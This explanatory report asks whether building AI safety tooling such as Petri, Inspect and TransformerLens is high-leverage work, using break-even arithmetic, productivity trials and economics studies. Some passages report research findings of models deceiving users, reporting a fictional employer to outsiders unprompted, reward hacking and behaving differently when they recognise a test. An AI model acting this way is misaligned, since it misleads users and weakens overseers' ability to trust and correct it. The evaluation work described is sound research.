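# Whether building safety tooling is high-leverage work for alignment researchers

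## What safety tooling is and what "high-leverage" means

Safety tooling is software and shared infrastructure built to help others do AI safety research faster or run experiments they otherwise could not. Some of the people who build it could instead do alignment research, which is work directly on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers and funders disagree about how good a use of those builders' time tooling is.

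A researcher who wants to find out whether a language model deceives its users has to put the model in a situation where it could gain from deception, and then watch what it does. *Petri* (2025), which announced a testing tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a similar scenario. The model advises a wealth management firm, and its files include a notice that from the next day it will be instructed to favour high-risk investments for every client because they bring in more fees. The model is meant to believe that nobody can see what it does with the files.

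Without a tool, the researcher has to write a lot of code for all of this before getting a first result. Some of it calls the model, and because providers have different rules about message order, code written for one company's model can fail on another's. If the model can run commands, more code has to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can't damage anything real. The researcher also has to invent the files and the firm. Then someone has to score the answers and organize the transcripts well enough for a sceptic to check them later.

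With Petri, the researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, sets up the environment and talks with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including user deception. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions with five auditors on 14 models, producing 7,770 transcripts, far more than a small team could read carefully. The researcher still decides what to test, and Anthropic found that the models of the time were not very good at inventing scenarios from scratch. Anthropic also advises users to read some transcripts themselves and check the judge's scores against their own reading.

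### Alignment, capabilities and conceptual work

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more able, as opposed to safer. A commenter on AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* also defined it by its aims. Ngo explains why it is hard to define by its effects. Big discoveries tend to be useful in places nobody predicted, as when physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that apply to objects on earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since they disagree about what the danger is. Much of machine learning is neither capabilities nor safety research, because it improves performance on some narrow task and has little bearing on general ability or safety.

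Ngo dislikes the definition by aims too. Under it, a reader could go through all the papers of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and still not know whether they count as alignment research, because the answer would depend on Olah's motives. Ngo instead counts research as alignment research to the extent that it deals with a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and tries to understand the cognition behind it. That may well be the better guide for someone handing out grants. But a definition by aims has a practical advantage for judging tools, because it doesn't assume anything about their effects. If a team writes a library for safety reasons, whether engineers elsewhere use it to make models stronger remains an empirical question.

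Conceptual work is research that mainly decides what the problem is, which questions matter and what results would mean, as opposed to running experiments. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) makes roughly this distinction. Conceptual research there means trying to get less confused about notions such as deception or power-seeking, and looking for solutions to the problems this uncovers. Applied research means testing the ideas by experiment and adapting existing fields of machine learning. adamShimi thought the field needed both.

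In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a narrower test. Research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, not by experiment or formal proof. Einstein's relativity, however deep, does not qualify because it made predictions that others could check. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include Nick Bostrom's early case, in 2014, for worrying about alignment at all, and a 2019 analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that a trained system develops goals of its own. An empirical example is a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which examined whether various auditing techniques could uncover a hidden objective in a language model.

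The line between conceptual and empirical work changes over time. Proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors began as pure argument and became testable as models improved. Most of the tools below serve experiments, so they mostly benefit empirical work directly, although faster results can also change what people think the problem is.

### The kinds of tool and the people who build them

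An evaluation framework is software for defining tests of a model, running them, scoring the results and keeping the logs. *Inspect*, the framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), splits a test into a dataset of prompts with target answers, "solvers" that get a response from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. A researcher can therefore run the same test on another company's model by changing one line, or keep the dataset and replace the scorer.

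Automated auditing tools such as Petri use an auditor model that can follow up on an odd answer or go back and try a different approach, whereas a typical framework test uses questions the researcher fixed beforehand. The two kinds of tool can be combined. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, so it did not have to write its own connections to most model providers.

Interpretability libraries let a researcher read and change the internal activity of a neural network. As a network processes a sentence, it produces large arrays of numbers that ordinary software discards after use. A library such as TransformerLens lets the researcher save those numbers at a chosen point, or overwrite them and see how the output changes.

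Shared computing power and experiment code are less visible. Researchers outside large companies often lack the processors for a big experiment, and many of them write the same routines for sending requests or training small models. Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, lists a $16,047 grant from Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for the computing costs of four trainee researchers. UK AISI offers software add-ons that run an evaluation's sandboxes on a cluster of machines or on rented virtual ones.

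AI assistants for researchers range from programs that search the literature to coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct software with little human help. The most advanced assistants would be the ones Carlsmith examines, AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, though "tool" is hardly the right word for them.

Companies, governments, nonprofits and independent programmers all build safety tooling. Petri began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. Inspect started in a government institute. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact maintains a companion collection of ready-made tests, which numbered more than 90 in September 2025. According to its appeal for funds, *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact has done this since January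 2025 under a contract with the same institute. Some independent programmers work on small grants. Anthony Duong received two grants of $10,000 to work on Inspect and the software around it. Over seven months, five of them unpaid, Duong wrote 56 contributions that the maintainers accepted.

### Leverage as a comparison

In this report, leverage means how much useful research an hour of someone's work adds, compared with that person's best other use of the hour. A valuable tool can therefore be a low-leverage project for the person who writes it. *Counterfactual impact* (2023), a piece of career advice from Probably Good, covers two ideas this definition relies on. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up, and replaceability is the chance that somebody else would have done much the same thing anyway.

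How much safety research is lost to tool-building depends on who does the building. Arcadia Impact's team includes software engineers who previously worked at Facebook and GoDaddy, and a technical lead who had spent about a year and a half as a research engineer at the AI Security Institute. An hour of maintenance by the technical lead probably takes more away from safety research than an hour by someone who would otherwise be writing commercial software, even if the code is identical. Alignment researchers therefore need a stronger reason to build tools than commercial software engineers do.

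Judging a tool's replaceability requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool, including which substitute people would have used. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates the idea with a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient lives, but with a spinal injury that the paramedics would have avoided, so the bystander did harm compared with what would otherwise have happened. The same article warns that a new project can keep someone else from starting a better one. This is a real risk with software because users who have settled on a mediocre framework are reluctant to switch.

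Put as a formula:

leverage = (research done with the tool − research done without it) ÷ (hours of building and upkeep × research per hour in the builder's best alternative)

Leverage above 1 means that building the tool was the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends 300 hours on a tool that saves 20 colleagues 40 hours each. That is 800 hours saved for 300 spent, or about 2.7 to 1. But if an older tool would already have saved each colleague 30 of those 40 hours, the new one saves only 200 more hours in total. Leverage is then about 0.7 if the builder's research hours are worth as much as the colleagues'. With the same tool and users, it is about 1.3 if the builder is a good programmer but an average researcher, whose research hours are worth half as much.

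The arithmetic counts an hour saved as an hour of research gained. 80,000 Hours makes a similar assumption when it suggests that an assistant who saves a researcher 10% of their time has 10% as much impact as the researcher. The assumption holds if the freed time goes into work as good as the rest. The arithmetic also leaves out experiments that nobody could have run without the tool, which may account for most of the value of some tools.

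None of this requires the builder to be the better scientist. A participant in the discussion *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a lawyer's comment that probably took ten minutes to write and would have taken the non-lawyers hours, if not days, to work out. The participant sees programmers who automate other people's work as a similar case.

### The next tool and the popular tool

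The decision to build a safety tool should depend on the value of one more tool now, although arguments for tooling usually start from tools that worked. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the standard illustration, in which 1,000 people have each contributed 10 units of value to some area but an additional person would contribute only 5. That person should decide based on the 5, even though the average would stay close to 10. Returns usually diminish in this way because people tend to fill the most obvious gaps first, but a first decent tool for a new kind of experiment could be worth more than the average earlier tool.

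Lists of successes make the average look even better. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal, lists two July 2023 grants among its best early ones: $2,500 for Neuronpedia and $25,000 for the researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became interpretability infrastructure that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom used his grant to release SAE Lens, a library for a technique that breaks a network's activity into more readable parts. These are striking results for such small sums, but Manifund picked them in hindsight to show its grants at their best. A funder considering another library proposal would also need to know how the ordinary grants turned out.

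Popularity is also different from leverage. In a comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens*, a request for funding, a supporter of the library counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on it. The count is good evidence that people find the library useful, but it doesn't show what the repositories' owners would have done without it. They might each have lost a week, picked another library the same afternoon, or dropped the project.

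Usage counts can also understate a tool's value. Duong wrote a package for running Inspect's sandboxes on a commercial cloud service, and Meridian Labs later based its own version on it. People who use Meridian's version benefit from Duong's work but aren't counted as users of the original. A tool with few users may also matter a great deal if those users had no other way to run their experiments.

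### The main positions

Supporters hold that a good tool makes many people more productive, and Nanda, who created TransformerLens, told Manifund's donors that open-source tooling is especially valuable to researchers outside the big organisations. Others worry that tooling draws talent away from conceptual work, which adamShimi thought in 2021 was already dwarfed by applied research. A further objection is that tools go out of date as models change unless the builder keeps working on them. And some doubt that safety tools favour safety. They argue that most research is dual-use in practice, as *Anti-Slop Interventions?* puts it, and that better tools for studying models will help capabilities research just as much.

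## How a shared tool multiplies research, and how large the effect can be

A shared tool can add research by saving time on work people already do, by making new experiments possible, or by letting newcomers start.

The most obvious benefit of a shared tool is that it saves time. A researcher comparing models from five companies can finish sooner by using a framework's existing connections to all five instead of writing their own.

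Petri's pilot is closer to a new experiment, because without an automated auditor a small team would have run a different and much smaller study, perhaps of a few dozen conversations.

Newcomers are affected mainly by the time and effort of getting set up, which is the greatest burden for people who don't yet know whether a project will work or whether they will stay in the field. An established researcher with colleagues to ask can probably work around a missing tool in a week or two, but a student on a three-month fellowship might lose much of that time or pick another subject.

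### How much time a tool can save

Let *f* be the share of research time that a tool touches, and *s* the number of times faster that share becomes. Research that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about the limits of parallel computing.

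If a tool touches 30% of someone's research time and makes that part twice as fast, a year's work takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 years, so the speedup S is 1.18. If it makes that part ten times as fast, S is 1.37. Even a tool that did that part instantly would only bring S to 1/0.7, or 1.43, because reading, choosing the question, waiting for training runs and arguing about the results would take as long as before.

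The share of work a tool speeds up usually matters more than how much faster it makes that work. In this example, doubling *s* from 2 to 4 raises S from 1.18 to 1.29, whereas doubling *f* from 30% to 60% raises it to 1.43. The formula also provides a quick check on large claims, since a tool can double someone's output only if it speeds up at least half of their work.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented, to illustrate the reasoning. A tool has *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 2, so a user with no alternative gains 0.18 researcher-years per year. But 60% of the users would otherwise have had a substitute with *s* = 1.5, which would have given them an S of 1.11 anyway. Those users gain only about 0.07. The average gain attributable to the tool is

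0.4 × 0.176 + 0.6 × 0.065 ≈ 0.11 researcher-years per user per year.

The tool takes one person-year to build and half a person-year annually to maintain, or 2.5 person-years over three years of use. Each user gains about 0.33 researcher-years in that time, so the tool breaks even at about 8 users. With 200 users, it adds about 22 researcher-years every year.

With eight users, a tool only breaks even, which is a leverage of 1, so the builder might as well have done research. A builder who is twice as productive a researcher as the typical user needs about 15 users to break even. Builders also can't know beforehand whether anyone will use the tool. If only one tool in four finds users, and the builder abandons each of the others after a year, the successful one has to make up for 5.5 person-years of work, which takes about 17 users.

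The most important assumption is what people would have used without the tool. The number of users affects the total just as much, but builders can at least count users. They can't observe which substitutes people would have found, because nobody had to look for one, and if many people want a tool, somebody else would likely have written it. The table changes only the substitute and keeps the tool and its cost the same.

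| What users would have had otherwise | Gain per user per year (researcher-years) | Users needed to break even | Yearly gain with 200 users (researcher-years) | Leverage with 200 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 5 | 35 | 42 |
| 60% a tool with *s* = 1.5, the rest nothing | 0.11 | 8 | 22 | 26 |
| Everyone a tool with *s* = 1.5 | 0.07 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Everyone a tool with *s* = 1.9 | 0.01 | 77 | 2 | 2.6 |

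Knowing that a tool has 200 users is therefore not enough to tell whether it is one of the best projects in the field or a fairly ordinary one.

The example covers only saved time. A newcomer who does a full year of useful research because of the tool, and would otherwise have done none, adds as much as nine ordinary users. So a few such newcomers could be enough to justify building a tool, if the tool was what got them started.

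### Researchers' own estimates

Some researchers expect tooling to speed up research by far more than a factor of 1.18. In a forum post, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that tooling alone could make their research 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The estimate assumes that AI models stop improving and that people spend another 6 to 12 months building better software around them. The research was on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's learned numbers into simpler parts.

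The team had spent most of its time training small "toy" models under many different settings, studying the charts to work out what was going wrong, and then trying again with more settings or a modified training method. They had more than 20 possible training objectives to compare and couldn't try everything at once. The researcher imagined many AI agents that would each repeat this loop a few times while people read a shortlist of results and decided where to look next. The models of the time would probably have been too weak to design good new training methods, but one of their suggestions might still have given a strong researcher an idea.

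Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times, for the same research agenda and the same baseline. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measures of success were less clear, and more of the work was thinking hard about which variant to try.

The formula explains the drop. A speedup of 3 to 5 times requires the tool to affect at least 67% to 80% of the work, while 1.5 to 2 times requires only 33% to 50%. Better software does little to shorten a three-hour training run, and it couldn't yet do the hard thinking, so it could help with a smaller share of the work than before.

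The researcher stood by the higher figure for the earlier toy-model work, and blamed the mistake on generalizing too far from the previous 6 to 12 months. Other tool-builders may well make the same mistake, since people tend to think of a tool while doing the work it would speed up, and the research may have moved on by the time the tool is ready.

A commenter on the post agreed that researchers spend a ridiculous amount of time on routine work, but doubted that this work was easy to automate. With more spare time, the commenter would have built better infrastructure by hand rather than give the work to agents. This is also an argument for tooling, though a more modest one.

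### How well people judge their own speedup

These are forecasts, and forecasts of speedups are often wrong. People also misjudge speedups they have already experienced. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers defined the tasks before the flip, so writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces with AI could not count as higher productivity. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet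 models.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for safety researchers now, because the tools date from early 2025 and the programmers knew their projects unusually well and had to meet high standards for code. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is more relevant to safety tooling. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they logged their own hours on every task, and users who feel that a library saves them a third of their time usually haven't measured it.

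METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

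METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. And some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. A trial of a well-liked safety tool would have the same problem, because its most enthusiastic users would be the least willing to work without it.

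Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate how much useful research a tool adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people take on tasks that AI has made quick even when the tasks aren't very important. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, so it looks like a large speedup, but the project hardly needed it.

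The value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trials, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

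The dashboard problem applies to the break-even example too. If half of the freed time goes into things that hardly matter, the tool needs about 15 users instead of 8 to break even.

### Evidence from other sciences

Trials like METR's follow individuals through tasks that take hours, so they can't show whether a shared resource leads a whole field to do more research. Economists have studied that question in other sciences. The main difficulty is telling whether a heavily used resource caused more research or was just connected with a topic that would have been popular anyway.

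Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying biological resource centres, which store cell lines and other living materials, verify their identity and supply them to scientists on equal terms. Without a centre, a scientist usually has to ask the laboratory that developed the material, which may not want to help a rival and may send a contaminated sample. In the 1980s and 1990s, three collections moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. Two moved because the institutes holding them were short of money, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs.

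Furman and Stern matched 108 articles that described materials in these collections with 108 control articles from the same journals, most on similar subjects, and compared how citations to each article changed after the move. In the 2010 draft of their paper, they estimated the increase at 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40% in the first years after the move and more than 125% ten years later.

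Without the comparison over time, the effect would have looked much larger. Articles on the deposited materials received over 220% more citations than the controls, but a good part of that difference existed because the materials were already more important. Counts of a safety tool's users can overstate its effect for the same reason.

Furman and Stern also found evidence that the move added research rather than merely shifting scientists from one material to another. Closely related articles by the same authors gained citations after the move, whereas switching would be expected to reduce them. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%, which suggests that the centre brought in new users as well as helping existing ones. The increase was also larger where scientists had less reason to trust the original result. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*,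 it was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones.

Furman and Stern's rough cost comparison is the closest this literature comes to measuring leverage. They assumed that adding a material to the centre cost $10,000, the top of the range in an earlier survey. For an article from a biology department outside the top ten, that paid for about 9.7 extra citations over five years, or roughly $1,030 each. The lowest available estimate for citations from newly funded research is $2,887 each. For the materials actually in the study, the centre's citations cost less than a tenth as much as those from new research.

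This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund infrastructure, but the materials and the centre already existed. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably paying someone to check, document and publish a research group's existing code. Writing a new framework costs more and is riskier.

### What happens when a tool becomes easier to get

The best evidence about newcomers comes from two kinds of genetically engineered mouse whose patents were controlled by the chemical company DuPont. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice are prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had to get a costly licence and report their progress to DuPont every year. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements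 with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not cover mice made by other methods.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used those other mice as the comparison group. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that first described it, so citations to the article show who is using the mouse and for what. The agreements covered 130 of the 2,171 mice in the sample. In a 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues estimated that the agreements raised annual citations by 30%. The estimated increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year transition period and 43% later.

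Most of the growth came from new people. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%. Among those who had, the estimated rise was 13%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The research also spread into new subjects. Keywords that had never appeared in work on a given mouse became 26% more common, while familiar keywords showed no significant change. The American Economic Association attributes this to the risk of paying upfront. A laboratory with a proven line of work will keep paying, but one with an odd idea will hesitate because the experiment may lead nowhere.

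The agreements affected research with the two kinds of mouse differently. Scientists could already get Onco mice before the agreements, although DuPont claimed rights over later uses, while access to Cre-lox mice was very limited. Opening up Cre-lox mice raised citations in basic-research journals by 120% and left citations in applied journals unchanged. For Onco mice, citations rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. The Cre-lox estimate is based on only 28 mice, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the pattern fits the idea that getting a tool for the first time lets researchers pursue new questions, whereas easier terms for a tool they already have mostly help them take existing work further.

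Free access might also have discouraged scientists from making new mice, since they could expect less profit. In the published version, Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice.

A sudden fall in cost can change which skills a research team needs. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, studied what happened after hackers made the Kinect, the motion-sensing camera for Microsoft's games console, usable for other purposes. Motion sensing became much cheaper for researchers. Teams came to depend less on motion-sensing specialists and more often included specialists from other fields, who joined by working with generalists. In AI safety, the equivalent might be a psychologist who can test a model for manipulation without first becoming a machine learning engineer. The study suggests that such a person would still need a collaborator who knows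 something of both fields.

### Methods papers and what their citations mean

Advocates of tooling can also point out that scientists cite methods papers more than almost anything else. According to Nature, the most-cited article of all time is a 1951 paper that describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution, and it has more than 350,000 citations. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), also in Nature, lists the 25 most-cited papers since 2000, and many of them are about methods or software. The sociologist Misha Teplitskiy observed that scientists say they value methods, theory and discoveries, but that in practice "the methods get cited more."

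Part of the explanation is convention. The method in the second paper on the list, a 2001 guide to analysing data on gene activity, would have been just as useful without the paper. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* (2025) recounts that the guide was written to give people something to cite, after journal reviewers had rejected references to a technical manual.

More importantly, citation counts, like the count of repositories that rely on TransformerLens, don't show what people would otherwise have done. Most of the scientists who cited the 1951 paper could presumably have measured their protein some other way, at least once alternatives existed. The four tools in the table above could have identical citation counts even though their yearly contributions range from 2 to 35 researcher-years. A ranking of the most-cited papers also leaves out the failures, as does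 Manifund's list of its best grants.

The studies of cells and mice are better evidence because they compare the same resource before and after a change that its users didn't choose. But they count citations, and a field can produce many more papers without getting much closer to solving its main problem.

### What carries over to AI safety

The finding about newcomers probably carries over best. Obstacles to getting started deter people who are trying something new more than people who already have a working method, and this isn't specific to mouse research. AI safety relies heavily on students and fellows on short programmes. If the mouse result holds for software, surveys of a tool's established users will miss much of its value, because the people it helped most might never have joined the field without it.

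Furman and Stern also give a reason to expect that too little of this work gets done. Scientists as a group benefit when somebody verifies and shares research materials, but each individual has little incentive to do it. The same is true of research code, because cleaning it up for strangers takes time a researcher could spend on the next paper, and most of the benefit goes to others.

The effects of shared software may be smaller than those Furman and Stern found, because they deliberately chose specialized materials with few close substitutes. A laboratory can't recreate a particular patient's tumour cells, however skilled its staff. Software is much easier to replace, and coding agents are making it easier still. They reduce the cost of building a shared tool, but also the cost of each user building a private one. Suppose that agents halve the cost in the break-even example, but also let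 every user build a substitute with *s* = 1.9. The tool then needs 39 users to break even instead of 8. This argument is weaker for tools whose value comes from everyone using the same one, such as a common format for test results.

The mouse agreements also removed a legal barrier, and once the parties had signed, the mice were available at little further cost. Much safety software is already free. Outsiders more often can't run an experiment because they lack computing power or access to a company's best models, and another library won't provide either.

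Cell lines can stay useful for decades, and the citation gain from depositing them was still growing after ten years. A tool for studying AI models has to become useful much sooner, and it lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. The 40% gain in the first years after a deposit is therefore a better comparison than the later 125%, and even 40% may be too high for software with good substitutes.

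Finally, AI safety is a small field. Thousands of laboratories might want an engineered mouse, while a specialized interpretability tool may have only a few dozen serious users. If those users had no good alternative, a modest tool can still save them several times the work it took to build. The field's size also limits how many newcomers a tool can turn into researchers, because a student who gets a first experiment running in an afternoon still needs a supervisor and, before long, a job.

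## What the adoption of evaluation frameworks shows

Some users of evaluation frameworks have explained publicly what they used before and why they switched. Their accounts give some evidence about how good the substitute would have been, which is the most important assumption in the break-even example. The best-documented case is Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024.

### How a test runs in Inspect

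One example in UK AISI's documentation tests whether a model can track what other people know. Each row of the dataset contains a short story, a question and a target answer. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry".

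The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model critique it. Models tend to answer in whole sentences, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target instead of requiring an exact text match. Inspect saves the results in a log, which the researcher can read in a browser one story at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to grade a saved log again with several other grader models, so a sceptic can check the grading without paying for the original run again.

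Tests of agents have the same parts. In a capture-the-flag test, the model must find hidden text on a Linux machine. The solver is a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command and reads the output until it submits an answer. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the hidden text.

The model's commands run in a sandbox, while Inspect itself stays outside and sends them in. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the institute built its own sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. Some could run Python safely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to files. The toolkit ranges from ordinary containers to full virtual machines for high-risk tests. The institute mainly worries about agents damaging something by accident, but it also tests whether an agent can escape.

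Outside developers can extend Inspect without changing its code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 extensions, 12 of them from outside the institute and Meridian Labs, which develop Inspect together. One, from the research group Transluce, searches and summarizes agent transcripts. Another, from Redwood Research, runs experiments on monitoring and controlling AI agents.

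Because every Inspect test has the same structure, one group can install another's test and run it on its own model with a single command. It can also reuse parts of the test. According to a UK AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public copy in Inspect Evals.

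### Apollo's switch

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* is the fullest account of an organisation changing frameworks. Apollo, which tests advanced AI agents, had spent about a year developing its own lightweight framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. The framework fitted Apollo's needs closely and checked data types more strictly than Inspect, which helps programmers catch some errors early. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks.

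Apollo was sceptical at first. It thought moving its existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. It also worried about losing control of design decisions and waiting longer for new features.

Apollo tried Inspect for three months, building and running tests on a large scale, and then decided to build all its new tests there. Inspect had web browsing tools and a mode for approving an agent's actions, which Apollo's own framework lacked, though Apollo didn't need all of the extra features yet. Apollo ran into problems that it judged fixable, and it was still discussing type checking and the handling of settings with Inspect's developers when it announced the switch. The developers often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. By the end of the trial, Apollo trusted them to maintain Inspect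 for at least a few years.

The largest time saving Apollo described was one it expected from future Inspect features, such as secure sandboxes and tools for tests that look inside a model, which would have taken Apollo months to build. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* later quoted the remark about months of work without mentioning that it was a forecast. Inspect did add the sandboxes, and the institute helped Apollo, METR and CAISI adopt them.

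### Other users and the software around Inspect

METR also switched to Inspect from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023. It made the switch with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. A member of its technical staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

METR then built *Inspect Hawk* to add what Inspect lacked. A researcher lists tests, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination on rented Amazon servers. It isolates each run, manages the credentials for model providers, controls who may see which model's results, and stores everything in a searchable database. It can also scan finished transcripts for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

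UK AISI needed similar infrastructure, and in June 2026 it published its methods, with code where it could, as the Engineering Playbook. The Playbook's five layers cover the evaluation framework, isolating tests, managing calls to model providers, the platform researchers work on, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The institute said it published the Playbook because every team attempting serious evaluation had been building this infrastructure from scratch, usually without documenting it.

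Inspect Evals deals with the same duplication for individual tests. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, explained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, with little peer review. The collection has more than doubled since September 2025, to over 200 tests. Over 50 people had contributed to Inspect's own code when the collection launched in November 2024, and more than 240 had by June 2026.

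Academic projects use Inspect too. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses it partly to make the toolkit easy for other researchers to extend and partly to encourage more people to adopt Inspect. *BenchMarker* cites AstaBench, another benchmarking project, as an earlier adopter.

Download counts are the least informative measure of adoption, despite their size. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* lists 115.5 million downloads by August 2026, including 3.7 million in the previous 30 days. These include downloads by automated systems, which may install a fresh copy each time they test a program. There can't be close to 3.7 million people evaluating AI models, so the contributors and the organisations that describe their use of the software are better evidence.

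### Petri

Petri shows what people can build on a shared framework. In the pilot Anthropic published with Petri's first release in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best safety scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

The transcripts also led to further experiments. Some models reported apparent wrongdoing by a fictional employer to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic's researchers read these transcripts, guessed which features of the scenario might be driving the behaviour, and varied them one at a time. The models were less likely to report when the company's leaders appeared uninvolved. But some still tried to when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were partly following the conventions of a story about corporate crime.

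Anthropic gives one direct comparison of working time. Its researchers had spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. If an afternoon is four hours, that is at least 16 times as fast. But the researchers already knew what the test should look like when they rebuilt it, and Petri's developers chose the example. Research as a whole would also speed up far less, because building tests is only part of the work.

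Petri has had serious use outside Anthropic. UK AISI ran a pre-release version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that the institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The later versions mostly try to make the scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenario descriptions, rewrote old ones, and introduced a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the rewritten descriptions and the classifier together reduced how often models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37% and the rewritten descriptions alone by 22%. The temptations also became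 subtler, and some models took fewer unrequested actions, probably because they never noticed the opportunity. This could make them look safer than they are.

In May 2026, Petri 3.0 separated the auditor from the model under test so that users can change either one. It also connected Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri looks for many. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish that makes the setting more realistic by testing the model inside real coding products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their own instructions and tools.

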